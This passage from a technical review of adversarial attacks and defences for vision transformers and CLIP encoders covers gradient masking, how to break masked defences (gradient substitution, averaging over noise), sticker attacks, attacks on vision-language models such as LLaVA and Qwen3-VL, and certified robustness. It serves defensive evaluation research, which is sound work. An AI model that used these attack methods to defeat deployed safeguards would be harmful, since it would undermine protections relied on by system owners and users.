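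- When Nie and colleagues trained the anchor of R-Adapt+ for 15 rounds instead of ten, accuracy on attacked Caltech256 images rose to 89.4%. Undefended CLIP reaches only 88.1% on clean ones. Longer training may have raised clean accuracy as well, but the anchor may also have learned to exploit traces that attacks on CLIP leave in an image.
- APGD usually does more damage than plain PGD to the model it targets. Here it does less damage to every version of R-Adapt, which could happen if APGD fits its perturbations more closely to a different encoder.

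The training-free version's results are also hard to explain by reduced sensitivity. With β = −0.8, the output of the first attention module still responds to the image 80% as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. This reversal could easily stop a perturbation fitted to the original CLIP from working, but an attacker who knew about it could adjust the perturbation to compensate.

Defences applied when a model is in use are commonly tested with attacks made against the undefended encoder. *Beyond False Stability* describes this as the standard setting for such defences in vision-language models. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds a protective perturbation to each image, likewise assumes an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence. Such results show how well a defence works against an unsuspecting attacker, but they can't support a comparison with FARE, because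 these attacks hardly test FARE.

If the attacks did target the original CLIP, R-Adapt+ leads FARE under attack only because it starts from a higher clean accuracy. It loses 9.8 points to attacks made for another encoder, whereas FARE loses 3.4. The 55.0% and 80.7% from the module swaps might then show how thoroughly each replacement disrupts an attack fitted to CLIP, rather than how hard the combined encoder is to attack. Attacking each combination directly would settle this. The findings of smoother weights and nearly constant attention output hold either way, since Nie and colleagues measured both without any attack.

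The training of R-Adapt+ has a related weakness. Ordinary adversarial training computes new perturbations as the network changes, but the formula for R-Adapt+ doesn't include this step. When Nie and colleagues adapted the method to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, they first generated 2,000 images that targeted its vision encoder and then trained the anchor on them. This procedure never trains the anchor on perturbations designed to defeat it.

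The tests on complete vision-language models are no more conclusive. They use V-Attack, which tries to make the model mistake one object for another, at 16/255. R-Adapt+ raised the share of LLaVA's captions that named the right object from 21.3% to 85.3%, and the share of correct answers to questions from 22.6% to 79.4%. On Qwen3-VL, the scores rose from 28.7% to 76.7% for captions and from 37.9% to 73.8% for questions. LLaVA's two undefended scores are identical to those in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, where V-Attack made its images on a separate copy of CLIP, so Nie and colleagues probably reused those images.

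### Training on blurred and noisy images

If ignoring fine detail makes an encoder robust, training on images without fine detail might help. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned copies of a Base vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, or Gaussian noise, which adds it. They call this training adversarial, but it uses common corruptions instead of attacks.

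Training on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, depending on how strong the training blur was. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images, but neither kind of training changed accuracy much on the other kind of image. Accuracy on unmodified images also stayed about the same.

The lack of transfer from blur to noise matters for the low-pass explanation. A network can learn to recognise objects when fine detail is missing and still respond to fine detail when it is present. R-Adapt's filter removes the detail, so the network doesn't have to learn to ignore it.

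Gao and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible for the improvement. They applied the final classifier to the class token after every layer and recorded the probability of the correct class. The models trained on the strongest corruptions gave it a higher probability than the others only in the middle to late layers, which seems to conflict with the module swaps. However, the classifier can't identify the correct class until the class token contains enough information about it, so the effect of a change in the first layer could also appear only later. Swapping modules between the original and fine-tuned models would distinguish an early change from a later one.

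To compare what the models represent, they trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. These networks break a vector down into a small number of active features. The features of a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar in the fine-tuned model as in the original. Brief training on blur therefore improved accuracy without changing the late features much.

Their attention measurements are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning may help a model focus on specific patches, but the original model's attention to blurred images appears more skewed towards certain patches than that of the fine-tuned models.

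## Whether the gains survive adaptive attacks, and what can be proved

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on the true value, because the attack can miss a harmful perturbation. This matters especially for changes to attention, because many of them alter the gradients that attacks follow.

### Weak attacks

A short attack may not use its whole perturbation budget. Aldahdooh and colleagues, who ranked vision transformers above convolutional networks for robustness, ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. If such an attack starts from the original image, a pixel value reaches the limit only when all ten steps move it the same way. If eight steps raise it and two lower it, it ends at 60% of the budget. Their PGD budgets for dense perturbations also went no higher than 4/255. They also ran AutoAttack, so their ranking doesn't depend on PGD alone.

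Attacks made for another network are often weaker still. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that adversarial images made on transformers also fooled convolutional networks, but not the other way round. Testing a transformer only with images made on a convolutional network would therefore make it seem robust. Similarly, images made for the original encoder are less likely to fool a modified one, which probably inflated R-Adapt's results.

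The flat parts of the softmax curve also weaken attacks. In the 196-patch example, the slope at a score of 16 is 0.00002, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so almost no gradient passes through the attention weight.

Randomness in a model adds noise to the gradient that an attack measures. Suppose the true gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel value is 1, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 5. A single measurement then has the right sign only 58% of the time. If the same holds for every pixel value of a linear model, a step that follows the measured signs has, on average, 16% of the effect it would have if every sign were correct. Averaging 25 draws of the noise raises this to 68%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 95%. A long attack with small steps does some of this averaging over its steps, but a ten-step attack can do little.

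### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers had all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen. The four masked defences they tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

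The attacks differed according to what was wrong with the gradients. When a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, the researchers used the real step to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Using the approximation for both worked far less well or not at all.

Athalye and colleagues note that this substitution can also help when a step is differentiable but its gradient is of little use. The squeeze in Yuan and colleagues' attention cap is such a step.

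Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back into itself. ProTransformer's solver does this for up to nine rounds in each attention layer. An attacker could run all the rounds to get the output, then compute gradients as if the layer took an ordinary weighted average. If this attack sharply reduced accuracy, much of the benefit of the extra rounds would have come from gradient masking.

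For randomised defences, the researchers averaged gradients over many draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw the model will use.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences without gradient masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. Later progress has required a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a model trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the scaling law they cite, the maximum is near 90%, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, almost a billion times as many.

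### A checklist, and a defence that passed it

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. The first four checks below cover them, and the last three follow from how their attacks worked.

- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to distinguish the classes by.
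- PGD should do more damage than FGSM. If a single step works better than many, the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Attacks without gradients should not beat attacks with them, because an attacker with full access knows everything the other attacker knows and more. The Square Attack exposed the encrypted transformers in this way.
- Random search should not find harmful perturbations that a gradient attack misses, even with 100,000 tries. Random directions are usually poor ones.
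- Further steps and restarts should no longer lower accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge.
- If the model is random, the attacker should average gradients over enough draws that more draws make no difference.
- At least one attack should target whatever the defence changed. A standard attack may never try the one route that the defence left open.

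Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not catch every case, but researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that parametric noise injection, the defence that learns how much noise to add during adversarial training, obfuscates gradients without showing any of the five signs. They trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten-step PGD and five random restarts. For the last column, they averaged each gradient over 25 draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S.

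| Network and budget | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seems to help in every row under ordinary PGD, but under PGD with averaged gradients, every noisy network does worse than its noise-free counterpart. On DeiT-S, revealing this took both averaging and repeated steps, since the noisy model still did better under one-step FGSM with averaged gradients.

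The deficit on DeiT-S is only weak evidence that the noise did harm, because it is small and the averaged attack computed five times as many gradients as the attack on the noise-free model. However, the apparent gain has disappeared. The noise raised DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 1.9 points at 2/255 and 3.7 points at 4/255. The noise may have weakened the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing, in which case the network received milder adversarial training.

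Popovic and colleagues added the noise to the networks in DeiT-S that process each token separately, not to its attention. Their experiment is still the closest available test of Pathade's proposal under averaged gradients, and its results are a reason not to accept a gain from noise without further testing. They also caution that averaging may not reveal every masked gradient.

This test matters most for HyCAS, the defence with random masks. Dhar and colleagues write that attackers who average over internal noise have often defeated earlier randomised defences, but their own attacker used a single random draw. They also raised the perturbation budget to 0.08 (about 20/255) and the number of steps to 100, and concluded that the resampled noise and projections "thwart extended optimization". Gradient masking has the same effect, so the result can't show that harmful perturbations have become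 rarer.

### Stickers under a stronger attack

Weak attacks have also distorted comparisons between architectures. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* tested how well networks resist a 16 by 16 pixel sticker when the attacker can choose its position. The attack tries 196 positions that line up with the squares of the encoder's grid and 169 where the sticker covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring squares. It optimises the sticker for 20 steps at every position, then keeps the most promising fifth of each type and optimises those for another 480 steps.

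The attack maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Unlike the usual loss, it doesn't flatten out when the classifier is very confident. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting an image as correct only if no sticker of either type fooled the network. XCiT is a transformer with added convolutions and a different form of attention.

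| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 14.5% |

*Patch-Fool* had reported 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50, but it used different test images, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A cleaner comparison uses the larger DeiT-B with the sticker fixed in the top left corner. Lovisotto and colleagues had measured 13.1% in this setting, and the new attack reduced it to zero with a sticker of the same size. It did so without an attention term, so the Attention-Fool loss may have been partly compensating for a weak optimiser.

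Transformers therefore resist stickers less than the earlier tests suggested, but those tests overestimated ResNet-50's resistance even more. The big gap between DeiT and ResNet nearly disappears once the attacker can choose the sticker's position and optimise for longer. This weakens the argument that attention is what makes an encoder vulnerable to stickers. Attention still determines how a sticker disrupts a transformer, but stickers can evidently disrupt convolutional networks almost as effectively by other means.

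The last column also gives a baseline for defences against stickers. Adversarial training raised DeiT-S's accuracy against them by 21 points, even though it used only dense perturbations. None of the attention changes has been tested against a sticker attack this thorough.

### Tests performed on the main methods

The table lists the attacks that researchers have tried on each method in image tasks. The last column gives the test that would add most to the evidence.

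| Method | Attacks tried | Most useful further test |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification loss with token-aware pooling | None, only corruptions and unusual photographs | AutoAttack and stickers |
| Doubly stochastic attention | None, only fog and noise | Stickers |
| DropKey | None, only hidden patches | AutoAttack |
| JaSMin | Four-step PGD, AutoAttack | An attack on the scores before the softmax |
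| Attention cap | PGD, AutoAttack, two attacks on the attention map | A steeper squeeze when computing gradients |
| PatchGuard | 1,000-step PGD, AutoAttack | Stickers |
| Robust density estimation | FGSM, PGD, SPSA | Stickers |
| ProTransformer | FGSM, seven-step PGD | An attack without gradients |
| Elliptical attention | FGSM, PGD, SPSA, AutoAttack | Stickers |
| QUEST | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | A sticker whose key matches many queries |
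| STRAP-ViT | Four older sticker attacks | Stickers with ordinary statistics |
| ViTGuard | PGD, stickers, an attack that keeps its two distances small | A longer version of that attack |
| Gradient Token Masking | Attacks made without knowledge of it | An attack that spreads its influence over more tokens |
| AVERT | Attacks made without knowledge of it, attacks that anticipate its removal step and its tests | Longer optimisation against the tests |
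| HyCAS | PGD, AutoAttack, larger budgets, up to 100 steps | Gradients averaged over the noise |
| R-Adapt | PGD and APGD, probably aimed at the original CLIP | Direct attacks on the modified encoder |
| TGA-ZSR | 100-step PGD, AutoAttack | None specific to the method |

Only the attention cap, ViTGuard and AVERT have been tested against image attacks tailored to the defence. TGA-ZSR, FARE and other forms of adversarial fine-tuning need no tailored attack because they change the encoder's weights but not the operations it performs. This makes their results easier to trust.

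Writing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, which is one reason so many of these tests are missing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write successful attacks on published image defences. Scoring can be automated by computing the defended model's accuracy on the attacked images. *AutoAdvExBench* described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of March 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. A developer could now have an agent attack a new attention layer before publishing it, though a failed attack would not prove that the layer is robust.

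### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Testing can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness. A certificate provides a lower bound on robustness by giving a distance, computed for one image, within which no perturbation can change the predicted class.

A known Lipschitz constant L gives such a distance almost for free. Measure changes to the image and to the list of class scores by their Euclidean length. A perturbation of length r then moves the scores by at most Lr. To change the prediction, it has to make the top score and the runner-up meet. The shortest way is to lower the top score by half the margin between them and raise the other by half, which is a move of length margin/√2. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

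r < (top score − second score) / (L√2)

Suppose a classifier with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 2.3 and "dog" 1.6. The margin is 0.7 and the guaranteed radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. With L = 10, the same scores would give a guaranteed radius of only about 0.049.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin is 10.2 at the picture itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 for its picture.

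The certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same within the certified radius, even if that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated size. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack, provided both measure the size of a change in the same way.

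Euclidean radii are hard to compare with limits on the change to each pixel value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. A certified radius of 1 would cover a change of only about 0.66/255 to every value. It would also cover changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum, but not a typical sticker, which changes hundreds of values by large amounts.

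Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, is another way to prove robustness and works for any network, including a transformer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p among the copies, the guaranteed radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.64.

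The probability has to be estimated, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Dhar and colleagues use 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. With these settings and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote guarantees a radius of only about 0.95. Running an encoder 100,000 times for every image would be impractical for most of its owners.

### Attention in certified networks

Designers certify a network in a single pass by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the product is not finite for a transformer. Layer normalisation, which transformers apply between these layers, causes a similar problem because it divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries. If the standard deviation is 0.01, small changes can grow about a hundredfold.

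A useful guarantee needs each layer's constant to be small as well as finite. If each of 12 layers could stretch a change tenfold, the whole network's constant L would be 10¹², and a margin of 1 would guarantee a radius of only 7 × 10⁻¹³. Certified networks therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1. JaSMin's bound describes only very small changes around one image and gives no radius. HyCAS claims a bound of 2, but it has no dot-product attention.

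Several designs replace the troublesome parts. LipsFormer, for example, scores tokens by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, normalises without dividing by the standard deviation, and weights the residual connections. In their review, Brau and colleagues consider such designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification. To their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

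### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing attention with fixed shifts that pass information between tokens on a grid. Each block moves a small share of every token's features one place left, right, up or down. Features that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shifts are the same for every image, so an attacker can't redirect them.

A shift rearranges numbers without changing them, so it preserves the length of any perturbation. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, possibly with a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges and preserve every distance. The filter of such a convolution has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

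The complete block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

Here X holds the tokens, p marks their positions, S is the shift and b is a constant. The learned matrices R and M are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. R mixes the features before the shift so the same features don't always move. The function σ takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. A final pooling step takes the square root of the sum of squares over all positions. Every step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the network does too.

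At each training step, LipNeXt multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, because an ordinary update would make the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. It approximates this rotation with a few matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for two radii. BRONet and LiResNet are earlier certified networks based on convolutions.

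| Certified radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 36/255 | BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improves substantially on LiResNet at a radius of 1. At 36/255, its certified accuracy is only half a point above that of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has about a twentieth as many parameters. The smaller radius is also tiny in practice, since spreading it evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

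LipNeXt's accuracy on clean images is still well below that of an ordinary Base vision transformer, which has far fewer parameters and which Aldahdooh and colleagues list at 81.8%. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth mattered less, with no improvement between 64 and 128 layers.

Hu and colleagues leave training on image-text pairs to future work, so LipNeXt isn't a replacement for CLIP. A certified encoder would limit how far an attack could move the vectors that a language model receives. The guarantee wouldn't extend to the language model's output, because the language model has its own attention layers and no useful bound on how it responds to those changes.

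### Errors in certificates

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo, a widely used certification method, that found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

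The power method, which estimates how much a matrix can stretch a vector, is a common source of error. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Underestimating by 5% in each of 32 layers would overstate the radius more than fivefold. Other methods avoid this error because they approach the true value from above.

LipNeXt doesn't use the power method, but it trains with low-precision numbers to save time. Its matrices are therefore only approximately orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. They don't report a false certificate for LipNeXt. Independently checking the final matrices at higher precision would show how large the error is.
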